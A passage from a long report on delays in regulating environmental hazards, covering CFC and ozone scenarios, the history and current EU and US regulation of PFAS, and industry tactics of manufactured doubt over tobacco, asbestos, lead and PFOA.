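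In the tropical lower stratosphere, by contrast, simulated ozone stays constant until about 2053, then collapses to nearly zero by 2058 because the air there has become cold enough for the kind of reactions that cause the Antarctic hole. Someone monitoring only that region would have seen no reason for concern for more than half a century, and then would have had five years to respond. That would have been far too short, because the CFCs already in the air last for decades.

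The result depends on the 3% growth rate, which makes production about ten times as large by 2065 as it was in 1987. Actual production was flat between 1974 and 1990, though partly because of the spray bans. The simulation also assumes that nobody reacts as the losses mount, so it estimates the benefit of acting at all but does not directly measure the harm from a delay of ten or twenty years.

In his Nobel lecture, Crutzen considered what would have happened if the industry had built its products around bromine instead of chlorine. He said that bromine is almost 100 times as destructive to ozone, atom for atom, though Mother Jones' *Our Lucky Ozone Escape* (2010) attributes a factor of 45 to him. He argued that the world would have had a severe ozone hole everywhere and in all seasons during the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to identify the cause.

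Mother Jones calls DuPont's choice of chlorine over bromine a matter of chance. That overstates it, because bromine is scarcer and more expensive, but concern for ozone played no part in the choice. When the industry began, nobody knew that either element could destroy ozone in the stratosphere, and Halley had no instruments to measure a loss until the 1950s. If bromine compounds had been cheaper, inspectors would have approved them for refrigerators as they did CFCs, and a regulatory lag of 22 years after the first warning could have been much too long.

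## PFAS, a correction still under way

The newest replacements for CFCs, known as HFOs, do little damage to the ozone layer or the climate. But some break down in the air into trifluoroacetic acid (TFA), which rain washes into soil and water. According to Scheringer and colleagues, TFA is extremely persistent and possibly toxic to reproduction. It is one of the PFAS, a family of fluorine compounds that industry has made since the 1940s. Governments have restricted a few PFAS and are still deciding what to do about the rest. The US EPA is trying to withdraw some of the limits it set two years ago.

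### Why PFAS last

Per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances (PFAS) all contain carbon atoms bonded to fluorine. This bond is one of the strongest in organic chemistry, according to the European Commission's *PFAS pollution*. In the best-known PFAS, fluorine replaces all the hydrogen along a chain of carbon atoms and shields the carbon, so bacteria and ordinary sunlight can hardly break the chain. Some PFAS partly break down, but usually into a smaller PFAS that lasts.

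The fluorinated chain also repels water and grease and withstands heat, so manufacturers use PFAS in rainwear, food packaging, cosmetics, medical devices, electronics and many industrial processes. The two most studied are PFOA, which was used to make Teflon, and PFOS, an ingredient of Scotchgard fabric protector and some firefighting foams. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency counts more than 10,000 PFAS, though the number depends on the definition.

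In 1972 the biochemist Peter Goldman, who had studied how enzymes break carbon-fluorine bonds, wrote that fluorocarbons posed "at least a potential threat to the environment" because they were very stable and people were using more of them. He had no evidence that PFAS harmed anyone, so his statement was not an early warning of harm. But a regulator who treated persistence alone as a reason for caution could have acted on it.

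### What the public learned, and when

In 1968 Donald Taves, a toxicologist at the University of Rochester, reported that human blood contained fluorine in a form that the standard fluoride test missed. In 1976 he and two colleagues found it in samples from blood banks in five American cities. They suggested that it was PFOA or something similar, and that it might come from treated fabrics and paper. Their work showed exposure but not harm, and few researchers followed it up.

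*Delayed discovery, dissemination, and decisions on intervention in environmental health* (Grandjean, 2018) reports that manufacturers had been making PFAS for over 60 years, but academic research on the health effects had appeared only in the last ten or so. Some early studies of exposure and toxicity, including manufacturers' own, became public only after 2000.

In May 2000, after talks with the EPA, 3M announced that it would stop making PFOS. *Emerging toxicological awareness of per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances* reports that 3M acted on evidence that the chemical persisted, built up in people and might harm them, and that production ended in 2002. In 2001 John Giesy and Kurunthachalam Kannan published a survey that found PFOS in wildlife around the world, including polar bears. Most scientists outside the industry had known almost nothing about PFOS two years earlier.

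### The C8 Science Panel

Much of the evidence on PFOA and human disease exists because of a lawsuit. DuPont had used PFOA, which it called C8, at a plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia, since 1951. In the late 1990s a local farmer, Wilbur Tennant, blamed a DuPont landfill for the deaths of his cattle. His lawyer, Robert Bilott, found references to PFOA in the company's files, and in 2001 he filed a second lawsuit for people whose drinking water contained the chemical.

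DuPont settled that case in 2004 and agreed to pay for research. The two sides chose three epidemiologists, the C8 Science Panel, to decide for each disease whether it had a "probable link" to PFOA, meaning that a connection was more likely than not among the residents covered by the settlement. If the panel found a link, DuPont could no longer dispute in those residents' lawsuits that PFOA could cause the disease. Residents gave up the right to sue over any disease for which the panel found no link.

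In 2005 and 2006, about 69,000 people who had drunk the contaminated water for at least a year filled in a questionnaire and gave blood. They could receive $400 for taking part. Their median blood level of PFOA was about seven times the national median.

A single blood sample can mislead, because a disease may change how quickly the body gets rid of PFOA. The panel therefore also estimated past exposure from the plant's emissions, how PFOA moved through air and groundwater, and where each person had lived. *PFAS*, a review of health risk assessment, describes how the panel combined these estimates with surveys of the whole group and with studies that followed people over time.

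In 2011 and 2012 the panel reported probable links with six conditions:

- high cholesterol
- ulcerative colitis
- thyroid disease
- testicular cancer
- kidney cancer
- high blood pressure in pregnancy

The large number of participants and the wide range of exposure, from slightly to heavily contaminated water, make these findings stronger than most in environmental health. But "more likely than not" is a lower standard than scientists normally require, and because the panel examined dozens of diseases, one or two might have seemed linked by chance. Results from other heavily exposed places don't always match. In Ronneby, a Swedish town where firefighting foam contaminated the water of a third of the residents, researchers found more diabetes, cardiovascular disease and bone fractures. People there had mainly taken in PFOS and a related chemical, PFHxS, which may explain the different results.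 The link with kidney cancer has held up best, and a later study of Americans with ordinary exposure also found it.

The settlement made it possible to answer a question that no regulator had paid to investigate on this scale. The answer came 61 years after the plant began using PFOA.

### Voluntary cuts and treaty listings

In 2006 the EPA invited eight large producers to cut PFOA and similar long-chain PFAS in their emissions and products by 95% by 2010, and to work toward eliminating them by 2015. *PFAS Molecules* describes this commitment as following 3M's lead. The EPA reported that all eight met the goals. But the program covered only companies that joined, and some production moved to firms in Asia that had not. It also left producers free to switch to other PFAS.

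The EU imposed the first binding restrictions in 2006, when it limited PFOS. Members of the Stockholm Convention have since listed four groups of PFAS.

| PFAS | Nominated | Listed | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| PFOS | 2005 | 2009 | 4 |
| PFOA | 2015 | 2019 | 4 |
| PFHxS | 2017 | 2022 | 5 |
| Long-chain perfluorocarboxylic acids | 2021 | 2025 | 4 |

Each listing also covers chemicals that turn into the listed one, so the listings apply to hundreds of substances. The reviews were fairly quick, and most of the delay came before nomination. Nobody nominated PFOA until fifteen years after 3M's announcement, although it resembled PFOS and researchers were already finding it in blood. PFHxS had served as a substitute for PFOS in some products.

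### Four reasons for slow action

Steffen Foss Hansen, who had earlier examined alleged false alarms, applied the approach of *Late lessons from early warnings* to PFAS with colleagues in 2024. As Scheringer and colleagues report, they identified four reasons for the lack of effective action:

- Authorities relied for a long time on voluntary measures by industry.
- They did not regulate PFAS in groups and had no accepted way to extend findings about a few well-studied chemicals to the others.
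- They focused on "significant risks", which become visible only after years of heavy use.
- PFAS had become part of so many products that they were hard to remove, a condition known as technical lock-in.

Scheringer and colleagues argue that regulators can't show a significant risk while a chemical's use is small, and that by the time the risk is clear, industry depends on the chemical. This is Collingridge's dilemma, and the legal requirement to prove a significant risk makes it worse.

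The criticism of voluntary measures needs some qualification. 3M ended PFOS production in two years, faster than any legislature acted, and promised in 2022 to stop making all PFAS by the end of 2025. Voluntary action seems to have failed mainly because a company that withdraws its own product can't stop a competitor from selling the same thing.

The dispute over exemptions in Europe shows lock-in. According to *Polluants éternels*, an AFP report on Boursorama, the European drug industry's federation warned that companies would move production abroad unless medicines received clear and lasting exemptions. The federation has an interest in saying so, but replacing a material in an approved medicine can take years of testing. *Avoiding the Next Silent Spring* finds that patents for PFOS kept increasing after the Stockholm listing, while those for PFOA recently fell. Patents are weak evidence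 of use, because many never lead to a product.

CFCs were also used in a huge range of products, yet governments phased them out much faster, so lock-in can't explain the delay in regulating PFAS by itself. The more important difference may be that CFCs were easier to regulate as a group. The Montreal Protocol first covered five CFCs, and scientists could say how all of them destroyed ozone and how much damage each did. PFAS are all persistent, but scientists know of no single way in which they all cause harm.

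### One chemical at a time, or the whole class

Regulators have usually assessed PFAS individually. In *The EU approach to PFAS (“forever chemicals”)*, published in November 2026, the European Court of Auditors found that restricting one PFAS takes five years on average, and that companies often replace it with another PFAS. Assessing the hazard takes a further six years on average, according to G4Food's *UE nu a reușit să limiteze substanțele chimice toxice „eterne”*.

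The auditors estimate that companies make and use more than 1,400 PFAS. If officials restricted ten at a time and each batch took five years, restricting them all would take 700 years, not counting any new ones.

The auditors' findings also weaken the case for REACH, the EU's chemicals law. A precautionary law does little about chemicals that fall outside its data requirements, and the auditors concluded that for PFAS the principle of "no data, no market" has largely remained theory. The Brussels Times' *EU failing to protect consumers from ‘forever chemicals’* reports that companies have never registered most PFAS under REACH, and that manufacturers don't always have to run safety tests. One example is PTFE, the polymer used as a nonstick coating.

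GenX shows how replacing chemicals one at a time can go wrong. DuPont introduced it in 2009 to replace PFOA in making Teflon and similar plastics. PFOA has a chain of eight carbon atoms, while the main chemical in GenX, HFPO-DA, has six and an oxygen atom in the middle. The body gets rid of HFPO-DA much faster, which was an improvement. But it is about as hard to break down in the environment, and it caused some of the same kinds of tumors in rats.

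| Year | What happened to GenX |
|---|---|
| 2009 | DuPont introduces it as a replacement for PFOA |
| 2015 | Scientists report finding it in North Carolina's Cape Fear River |
| 2017 | A newspaper tells residents that it is in their drinking water |
| 2019 | The EU classes it as a substance of very high concern |
| 2021 | The EPA publishes its assessment of the health risks |
| 2024 | The EPA sets a national limit for drinking water |
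| 2026 | The EPA proposes to withdraw the limit |

The EPA's 2021 assessment put the safe daily dose of GenX, a substitute for PFOA, at about a seventh of the one it had used for PFOA in 2016. This shows that regulators had no good basis for assuming the substitute was safe. It doesn't prove that GenX is the more dangerous of the two, because the agency has since concluded that PFOA is far more toxic than it had thought.

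A ban on the whole class would have stopped this substitution, but it would also cover very different chemicals. PTFE is a solid made of molecules too large to pass easily into cells, TFA is a small acid that dissolves in water, and other PFAS are gases. Industry groups argue that treating them alike ignores their different risks. Supporters of a class-wide ban answer that making PTFE has required PFOA or GenX, so even if the plastic is harmless, its production may leave harmful PFAS in the river beside the factory. Both arguments are sound, which suggests regulating the class by default and exempting individual uses where justified.

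### The European proposal

In January 2023, authorities in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden proposed that the EU restrict all PFAS together. Two committees of the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) have now examined the proposal, and they disagree about exemptions.

The committee on risk gave its final opinion on March 2, 2026. According to White & Case's *Europe’s PFAS restriction proposal is moving forward*, the committee favored a full ban, without the many exemptions in the original proposal. It reasoned that each year of emissions adds to a stock that doesn't go away, so the risk grows for as long as use continues.

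The committee on social and economic effects adopted its opinion on November 19. It supports a ban with exemptions for particular uses, as Greenberg Traurig's *EU-Wide PFAS Restrictions Move Forward Under REACH* (2026) explains. Companies would normally have 18 months to comply, but some uses could continue for 6.5 or 13.5 years. The committee had too little data to name every use that deserves an exemption. It did not assess eight sectors in detail, including military applications, printing and some medical uses, and recommended exempting them until that assessment is done.

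Both committees want companies with exemptions to control their emissions, for example with a PFAS management plan for each site. But the second committee lacked the information to weigh the costs and benefits of these measures, according to ABC Color's *La agencia química de la UE respalda restringir PFAS a escala europea* (2026).

The European Commission must now draft the law, and member states will vote on it. Boursorama reports that officials expect legislation in early 2027 and that the Commission has promised to ban PFAS in everyday products such as clothing and pizza boxes.

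One drawback of the class-wide approach is that, as the auditors found, the EU has started no new procedures to restrict individual PFAS since the five countries made their proposal. If the broad ban fails or ends up full of exemptions, Europe will have lost several years in which it could have restricted the worst remaining PFAS separately. Some member states, including Denmark and France, have meanwhile passed stricter national laws. Enforcement is also uneven, since a third of member states carried out no specific checks on PFAS restrictions between 2020 and 2025.

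### American limits on drinking water

The EPA's advisory level for PFOA in drinking water was 400 parts per trillion in 2009. The agency lowered it to 70 for PFOA and PFOS combined in 2016, and to 0.004 for PFOA alone in an interim advisory in 2022. None of these levels was binding. *Trends in the Regulation of Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances (PFAS)* reports that many states responded to the 2016 level by passing their own laws.

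*EPA Rollback Plan for PFAS Drinking Water Standards* (Jones, 2026) lists the first binding limits the EPA set for PFAS, in April 2024. Drinking water may contain at most 4 parts per trillion each of PFOA and PFOS, and 10 each of GenX, PFHxS and PFNA. The limit of 4 is roughly the lowest amount laboratories can measure reliably. The EPA's health goal for PFOA and PFOS is zero.

The rule also takes a small step toward grouping. For mixtures, utilities calculate a hazard index from the concentrations in parts per trillion:

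(GenX ÷ 10) + (PFHxS ÷ 10) + (PFNA ÷ 10) + (PFBS ÷ 2,000).

The index must not exceed 1. Water with 8 parts per trillion each of GenX and PFHxS meets both individual limits, but it fails because its index is 1.6. Judges reasoned similarly about lead in 1976, observing that two tolerable sources can add up to a dangerous total.

### Withdrawing a correction

Utilities had until 2029 to meet the limits. Water companies and industry groups sued almost immediately. A new administration took office in January 2025, and that May the EPA announced that it would keep the limits for PFOA and PFOS but extend the deadline to 2031, and would rescind the other limits.

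According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PFAS in Drinking Water*, the agency first tried to do this through the courts, asking the D.C. Circuit in September 2025 to strike down the parts of the rule it no longer wanted. It argued that it had itself not followed the required procedure for public comment. The judges refused in January 2026, finding the merits "not so clear as to warrant summary action", as National Law Review's *PFAS Drinking Water Rule Not Vacated (Yet)* (2026) reports. In March they also refused to put that part of the case on hold.

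On May 18, 2026, the EPA therefore began the ordinary process for changing a rule. One proposal would extend the deadline for PFOA and PFOS, and another would remove the limits for GenX, PFHxS, PFNA and mixtures. Neither proposal was final by November 21, according to Jones, so the 2024 requirements still applied.

The D.C. Circuit heard arguments about the original rule on September 18. The law requires the EPA to decide whether a contaminant needs regulating before deciding how to regulate it. For the chemicals it now wants to drop, the agency had proposed both decisions at once, which it conceded was improper. The judges repeatedly asked what harm the mistake had done, since the companies could still comment. They also questioned whether the evidence of contamination was sufficient. Chemours, the company DuPont created to take over this business, separately challenged the science on GenX.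 A lawyer writing in the National Law Review expects the limits for PFOA and PFOS to survive but is less sure about the others.

The Safe Drinking Water Act requires any revised standard to protect health at least as well as the old one, which should prevent such a rollback. The EPA's procedural argument may get around this requirement, because a limit that the agency never validly issued arguably doesn't need an equally protective replacement. The judges also considered whether the EPA can reverse a decision to regulate at all.

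PFAS show that governments can withdraw a binding restriction after adopting it, which would restart the decision lag. The timelines for earlier hazards don't account for this. A long implementation lag makes withdrawal easier. When the EPA announced its change of course, the limits were a year old and no utility had yet had to meet one. Few utilities had built new treatment plants, so abandoning the limits would waste little. In the formal model, an overseer can also drop an attribute she has just added, and the guarantee holds only if she keeps choosing the attributes that matter most.

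The EPA has reasons to remove the limits. Treatment is expensive, especially for small water systems, and a court might have struck down a rule issued through a faulty procedure anyway. The agency could also restore the limits later, and in April 2026 it included PFAS in a draft list of contaminants that may need regulation. But restoring them later would not protect people who drink contaminated water in the meantime.

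Some reversals get less notice because they affect information rather than limits. PBS News' *Trump administration stalled a survey of PFAS in wastewater* (2026) reports, citing two former EPA officials, that the government held up a study of which industries discharge PFAS. *EPA withdraws environmental guidelines designed to stop PFAS from entering drinking water* (Weston, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the EPA also withdrew guidelines for keeping PFAS out of drinking water. About 3.5 million people in North Carolina, one in three, drink water that contains PFAS.

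### The Superfund ruling

The same administration kept another PFAS rule. In 2024 the EPA had designated PFOA and PFOS as hazardous under the Superfund law, which lets the agency make polluters clean up contaminated sites or pay for the work. Business groups sued, and on August 18, 2026, the D.C. Circuit ruled unanimously for the EPA.

The Superfund law covers substances that "may present substantial danger". According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Rebuffs Challenge To EPA’s PFOA And PFOS Hazardous Substance Rule*, the judges held that the EPA doesn't have to prove that harm will occur, although the risk must be serious and real. This reasoning is similar to that used to uphold the lead rule fifty years earlier, and it removes one of Foss Hansen's four obstacles under this law. Fox Rothschild's *No Further Challenges To The Designation Of PFOA And PFOS* (2026) confirms that the ruling is final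 because the business groups did not appeal to the Supreme Court within the 90 days allowed.

The designation makes pollution more expensive but doesn't ban making or using the chemicals, and it covers only two PFAS. National Law Review's *EPA’s PFAS Superfund Rule Is Here to Stay* suggests that the EPA could use the same standard to add others.

A broader American ban on PFAS would be harder to defend in court. In September 2026 the Fifth Circuit struck down the EPA's rule on the solvent methylene chloride because the agency had judged the chemical as a whole. National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Vacates EPA's Methylene-Chloride Risk-Management Rule Under TSCA* explains that the EPA must show an unreasonable risk for each use. Doing that under the same law for thousands of PFAS in hundreds of products looks close to impossible.

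### Which lags are over

| Lag | PFOA and PFOS | The rest of the class |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Over: 2000 to about 2012 for PFOA | Over for a few, barely begun for most |
| Decision | Over: the EU restricted PFOS in 2006, and treaty members listed PFOS in 2009 and PFOA in 2019 | Still running for most: the EU has not adopted its group ban, and the EPA wants to withdraw some limits |
| Implementation | Still running: some uses continue, and American utilities have until at least 2029 | Begun only for the few with binding restrictions |
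| Recovery | Not begun in the strict sense, because use has not ended | Not begun |

The starting date is the year of 3M's announcement. Counting from the companies' unpublished studies would add decades. The end of the recognition lag is also debatable. Scheringer and colleagues note that PFOA was officially recognized as a human carcinogen only in 2024, 75 years after it came on the market. Using that date would double the recognition lag to 24 years.

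Even PFOA and PFOS are still in use in the United States. The EPA's website used to say that companies had phased out making and importing PFOA. After a campaign group complained, the agency changed the page to say that some production, import and use may continue, and that companies still make PFOS for a few purposes, according to UA.News' *EPA updates PFOA and PFOS production data in the US*. PFOA also forms when Inhance, a Texas company, treats plastic containers with fluorine. Inhance makes up to 200 million containers a year and maintains that the traces of PFOA pose no unreasonable risk. The EPA ordered it to stop in 2023 under its authority over significant new uses of chemicals, but a federal appeals court overturned the order because the company had been treating containers this way for decades.

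The earliest end date for PFAS as a class is in Europe. If the EU's ban took effect in mid-2027, most uses would have to stop by the end of 2028, and the longest exemptions would expire around the end of 2040, four decades after 3M's announcement. The eight sectors that ECHA's committee did not assess have no end date yet.

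## Manufactured doubt as a cause of delay

Companies that sold lead, asbestos, CFCs and PFAS all had a financial reason to hide evidence of harm or make it look weak. Doing so deliberately is called manufactured doubt. Documents from lawsuits prove that some companies did this, but establishing how many years it added to regulatory delays is much harder.

### What tobacco and asbestos executives wrote

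In December 1952, *Reader's Digest* reported that cigarettes caused cancer. The next year, researchers reported that mice painted with cigarette tar developed malignant tumors. The heads of six American tobacco companies hired a public relations firm and agreed in December 1953 to counter the research with other research. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) recounts that the research committee the companies set up spent most of its effort finding, funding and promoting work that contradicted the link with cancer. In 1954 the committee sent a pamphlet to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers. The aim was to create doubt, which a 1969 memo from the tobacco company Brown & Williamson called "our product."

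The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway call manufactured doubt the "Tobacco Strategy". Their *Merchants of Doubt* (2010) describes the part that a few prominent physicists, some of whom had worked with the tobacco industry, played in later disputes over acid rain, ozone depletion and climate change. *Doubt Is Their Product* (2008), by the epidemiologist David Michaels, describes consulting firms that do similar work for other industries. A firm may reanalyze an unwelcome study under different assumptions until the finding weakens, and regulators then have to spend time answering the reanalysis.

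The tobacco campaign began in 1953, the year scientists became confident that smoking causes cancer, according to the United Nations comparison. It could therefore do little to lengthen the recognition lag, and mainly affected what the public and lawmakers believed afterward.

When a trade magazine wanted to print an article on asbestosis, Sumner Simpson, the president of Raybestos-Manhattan, wrote to a lawyer at Johns-Manville, another asbestos manufacturer. In the letter, from October 1935, he said that the less people said about asbestos, the better off the companies would be. The lawyer agreed. Asbestos companies also paid for animal research at the Saranac Laboratory in New York State, on terms that gave them control over publication. In 1943 the laboratory's director found many tumors in mice that had breathed asbestos, but the report published in 1951 left out the cancers.

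Simpson wrote his letter five years after the British government published its survey of asbestosis, so keeping the disease out of an American magazine could not hide it from anyone who read the medical literature. Withholding the tumor results probably mattered more, because strong public evidence on lung cancer did not appear until 1955.

### Kehoe's promise

At the Surgeon General's conference in May 1925, Robert Kehoe, the leading researcher on lead, promised that if anyone showed leaded gasoline to be an actual danger to the public, its makers would stop selling it at once. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) argues that this promise committed the industry to very little. Sales would rightly continue if the fuel was harmless, but if it was harmful, proof would take a long time and the public would bear the risk until then. M. de M. Touart,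 a New York hospital director, suggested the opposite rule, that companies withhold the fuel until someone had conclusively shown it was not poisonous, but the conference did not adopt it.

The lead industry then gained control of most of the research that could have met Kehoe's test. The Public Health Service took his advice to leave further studies to the companies. The industry built and equipped his laboratory at the University of Cincinnati and paid his salary, except for one dollar a year that came from the university. He was also medical director of the Ethyl Corporation.

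Kehoe found lead in workers who did not handle the additive and concluded that lead was a normal part of the human body. When critics objected that these workers might still have been exposed at the plant, he measured lead in villagers outside Mexico City and found it in them too. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, points out that the villagers cooked in and ate from pottery containing lead, which Kehoe had measured and dismissed. His readings may have been accurate, but both groups had been exposed to lead. Patterson corrected this mistake forty years after the conference with his estimate of natural lead levels.

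Kehoe may have been honest, and he seems to have been sure that he was right. When a journal asked him to review Patterson's 1965 paper, he recommended publishing it, partly because he expected its faults to embarrass Patterson. His near-monopoly on lead research could have delayed correction even if he believed everything he said, because few independent researchers had the money to check his work.

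The industry also put pressure on Patterson. He recalled that visitors from Ethyl offered to support research that would produce results favorable to them. Needleman reports that after that meeting Patterson lost contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute. Needleman was also a target of the lead industry, and part of this account comes from a letter Patterson wrote him in 1992.

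The EPA had similar trouble finding independent advice. It commissioned the National Research Council to review airborne lead, but several of the panel's members and consultants had ties to oil and additive companies. Bridbord and Hanson write that the agency therefore did not base its health assessment on the 1972 review. The lead industry used the review in its publicity.

### Silence about PFAS

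*The Devil they Knew* (Gaber, Bero and Woodruff, 2023) examines 39 documents, dating from 1961 to 2006, that Robert Bilott obtained through his lawsuits over PFOA. The researchers read each one for six tactics that earlier studies had found in other industries. They also searched the published literature up to 2002 to see when the same information had become public.

| Year | What the company documents record |
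|---|---|
| 1961 | DuPont's chief toxicologist finds that Teflon materials enlarge rats' livers at low doses |
| 1970 | A DuPont memo describes PFOA as highly toxic when inhaled |
| 1978 | A DuPont doctor finds raised liver enzymes unusually often among exposed workers |
| 1979 | Two dogs die two days after a single dose of a PFOA salt |
| 1981 | DuPont records birth defects in two babies from eight pregnancies among workers |

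After the liver tests, DuPont sent samples to two laboratories that defined the normal range differently. It used the more permissive range and concluded there was no conclusive evidence of a problem. After the birth defects, it moved women away from PFOA but told employees it knew of no evidence that the chemical had caused birth defects at DuPont. Eight pregnancies are too few to establish a cause, but they were a good reason to investigate and to tell the workers.

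Gaber and colleagues found evidence of four of the six tactics, mainly the suppression of unfavorable research. They describe the industry's influence as "the production of silence" more than the manufacture of doubt.

They put the gap between private and public knowledge at 40 years in one place, more than 30 in another and at least 21 in a third. The 40-year figure compares two different kinds of evidence, the toxicity that DuPont knew about in 1970 and the C8 Science Panel's findings on human disease, which began to appear in 2011. Independent journals had published animal studies showing liver damage and tumors from the 1980s onward, and some researchers had warned in print that PFOA might be a severe health risk. The 21-year figure is therefore a safer estimate of how far the companies were ahead of public knowledge. *Pediatric effects of forever chemicals may last for a long time* adds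 that 3M researchers had found PFOS and PFOA in fish in the 1970s, more than twenty years before the public survey of wildlife.

The 39 documents come from one lawyer's cases, so evidence of other tactics may exist elsewhere. Gaber and colleagues found no sign in them that companies had paid for favorable research, but *Guideline levels for PFOA and PFOS in drinking water* cites other industry documents that describe a defense strategy to "command the science" on PFAS.

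American law already required companies to report substantial risks to the EPA. The agency pursued DuPont for failing to do so, and the company settled for $16.45 million in fines and environmental projects. The settlement was a record for the agency but less than 2% of what DuPont earned from PFOA products in a year.

Counting from DuPont's 1961 liver study instead of 3M's announcement would add 39 years to the regulatory lag for PFAS.

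### The campaigns against Carson and the ozone theory

Before *Silent Spring* came out in 1962, the pesticide maker Velsicol warned Rachel Carson's publisher that it might sue. Monsanto published a parody about a year without pesticides. The book still became a bestseller and won the support of President Kennedy's science advisers, but the United States did not cancel most uses of DDT until 1972. Because the attacks failed to discredit the evidence, they can't explain much of the delay, although industry lobbying on particular rules may explain some of it.

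CFC makers also disputed the evidence. In 1975 DuPont ran newspaper advertisements promising to stop making the chemicals if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone. Aerosol companies sponsored an American tour by Richard Scorer, a British scientist who dismissed the ozone-depletion theory. DuPont's promise closely resembled Kehoe's, but DuPont announced a phase-out in March 1988, soon after scientists confirmed the cause of the ozone hole.

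A demand for proof does less damage when somebody independent can pay for the research. DuPont had commercial reasons to keep its word, but it also did not control the evidence. Governments paid for most of the satellites, aircraft and ground stations that measured ozone, whereas Kehoe's laboratory produced most of the evidence about lead.

### Does funding predict findings?

In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 reviews of the health effects of passive smoking. After accounting for each review's quality, topic, year and peer-review status, they found that only an author's ties to the tobacco industry predicted a conclusion of no harm. In 2005 Frederick vom Saal and Claude Hughes counted animal studies of low doses of bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics and can linings.

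| Study | What the researchers counted | Industry-linked | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnes and Bero | Reviews concluding that passive smoking is not harmful | 29 of 31 | 10 of 75 |
| vom Saal and Hughes | Studies reporting effects of low-dose bisphenol A | 0 of 11 | 94 of 104 |

Such large differences are very unlikely to be due to chance, but they don't prove that anyone falsified a result. A company can hire scientists who already agree with it, or favor methods that tend to give the answer it wants. Vom Saal and Hughes pointed out that some industry studies used a strain of rat that responds poorly to estrogen, the hormone that bisphenol A mimics. The counts also don't show which side is right. Academic researchers find it easier to publish an effect than a failure to find one, which may have inflated the 94. Vom Saal was also a leading advocate of the view that low doses matter.

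Funding can mislead even when the research is sound. Weatherall and colleagues discuss "industrial selection", in which a company gives more money to scientists whose existing methods or topics suit it. Makers of certain heart drugs funded studies of irregular heartbeats, which the drugs reduced. Later studies measured deaths and found that the drugs increased them. The tobacco industry supported Wilhelm Hueper's research on asbestos and lung cancer, which was correct but also useful to companies that wanted to blame lung cancer on something other than cigarettes.

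Industry can also influence the standards for judging evidence. Many regulators rate the reliability of toxicology studies with the Klimisch score, which scientists at the chemical company BASF proposed. Mandrioli and Silbergeld (2015) argue in *Evidence from Toxicology* that the score gives too much weight to whether a laboratory followed official guidelines and too little to whether the study was well designed. Industry laboratories usually follow these guidelines because they test products for regulatory approval, but many university laboratories do not follow them.

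### False balance and waiting

A few dissenting experts can create an impression of wide disagreement. In experiments published in 2016, the psychologist Derek Koehler told participants how many members of an expert panel took each side of a question. Participants who also read a comment from one expert on each side perceived less agreement overall than those who saw only the counts, and distinguished less clearly between near-unanimous panels and divided ones. They were also less likely to think that experts agreed strongly enough to guide government policy.

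*The Policy Dystopia Model* notes that news organizations often report scientific "controversies" about tobacco uncritically, which leads some people to conclude that a study can support any position.

People can also favor delay when nobody is misleading them. In a study published in 2007, John Sterman and Linda Booth Sweeney gave 212 graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology a short description of climate change, which explained that people were emitting carbon dioxide about twice as fast as natural processes removed it. They asked the students to sketch the emissions that would let the concentration in the air level off, and 84% drew something physically impossible. A common mistake was to level emissions off while they were still above removal, which is like expecting a bathtub to stop filling while the faucet runs faster than the drain.

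Anyone who reasons this way will think it safe to wait for clear harm, because they will expect the harm to stop growing soon after emissions do. The same arithmetic applies to PCBs, CFCs and other persistent pollutants. A sketching exercise is very different from a government's decision, but the participants were highly educated and had no stake in the outcome. If they misjudged the danger of waiting, part of the historical delay would probably have happened without deception.

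### How true results can mislead

Weatherall and colleagues built a computer model to find out whether a propagandist could mislead policymakers using only genuine results. It works as follows.

1. Scientists compare an old treatment, which works half the time, with a new one. They know that the new one is slightly better or slightly worse, but not which. In fact it is better and works, say, 55% of the time.
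2. Scientists who favor the new treatment test it on a fixed number of patients each round. They share their results with the colleagues they are connected to, and everyone revises their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.
3. Policymakers start out skeptical. They do no research and learn from the scientists they listen to.
4. A propagandist sees every result and sends policymakers only those that make the new treatment look worse.

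In many simulations, the scientists became almost certain of the truth while the policymakers became almost certain of the opposite.

In the model, the new treatment works either 55% or 45% of the time, so each success multiplies the odds that it is better by 55/45, about 1.22, and each failure divides them by the same number. The odds therefore change only with the difference between successes and failures. Suppose scientists test the new treatment on 1,000 patients in one round, with 550 successes and 450 failures. A policymaker who listens to half of the scientists hears of 50 more successes than failures, on average. How much the propagandist can add to this evidence depends on how the scientists divided the patients among their studies.

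| Studies | Share with more failures than successes | Balance heard from scientists | Balance added by the propagandist | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 studies of 1 patient | 45% | +50 | −450 | −400 |
| 100 studies of 10 patients | 26% | +50 | −79 | −29 |
| 10 studies of 100 patients | 13% | +50 | −8 | +42 |
| 2 studies of 500 patients | 1% | +50 | −0.2 | +50 |

A policymaker who initially gives the new treatment a 25% chance of being better lowers that to about 0.1% when each study has 10 patients, but becomes almost certain that it is better when each has 100. The treatment and the total number of patients are the same in both cases. Small studies are more likely to produce misleading results by chance, and the propagandist can share each of these as a real finding.

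Part of the effect comes from policymakers hearing some results from both the scientists and the propagandist. If the policymaker in this example ignored repeats, the propagandist's contribution would fall by half. That would bring the policymaker back toward the truth if each study had 10 patients, but not if each had 1. Weatherall and colleagues also tried a version without repeats and found a similar pattern, though the propagandist had less influence.

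Adding more researchers doesn't necessarily help. If policymakers still listen to the same number of scientists, a larger field mainly gives the propagandist more misleading results to choose from. A long scientific debate often helps scientists avoid settling on the wrong answer, but it can also do harm by giving more time to a propagandist who is winning.

A propagandist who pays for research is most effective when they divide it into the smallest possible studies and publish only the failures. Funding research this way often works less well than sharing other people's results, costs more and is easier to expose.

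The model also includes a journalist who reports one result from each side every round. From 1949 to 1987, the federal Fairness Doctrine required American broadcasters to cover controversial topics in a balanced way, and Oreskes and Conway report that the tobacco industry used the rule to demand airtime. In the simulations, the journalist's balanced reporting slowed policymakers' progress toward the truth but never reversed it, because results favoring the better treatment are stronger on average.

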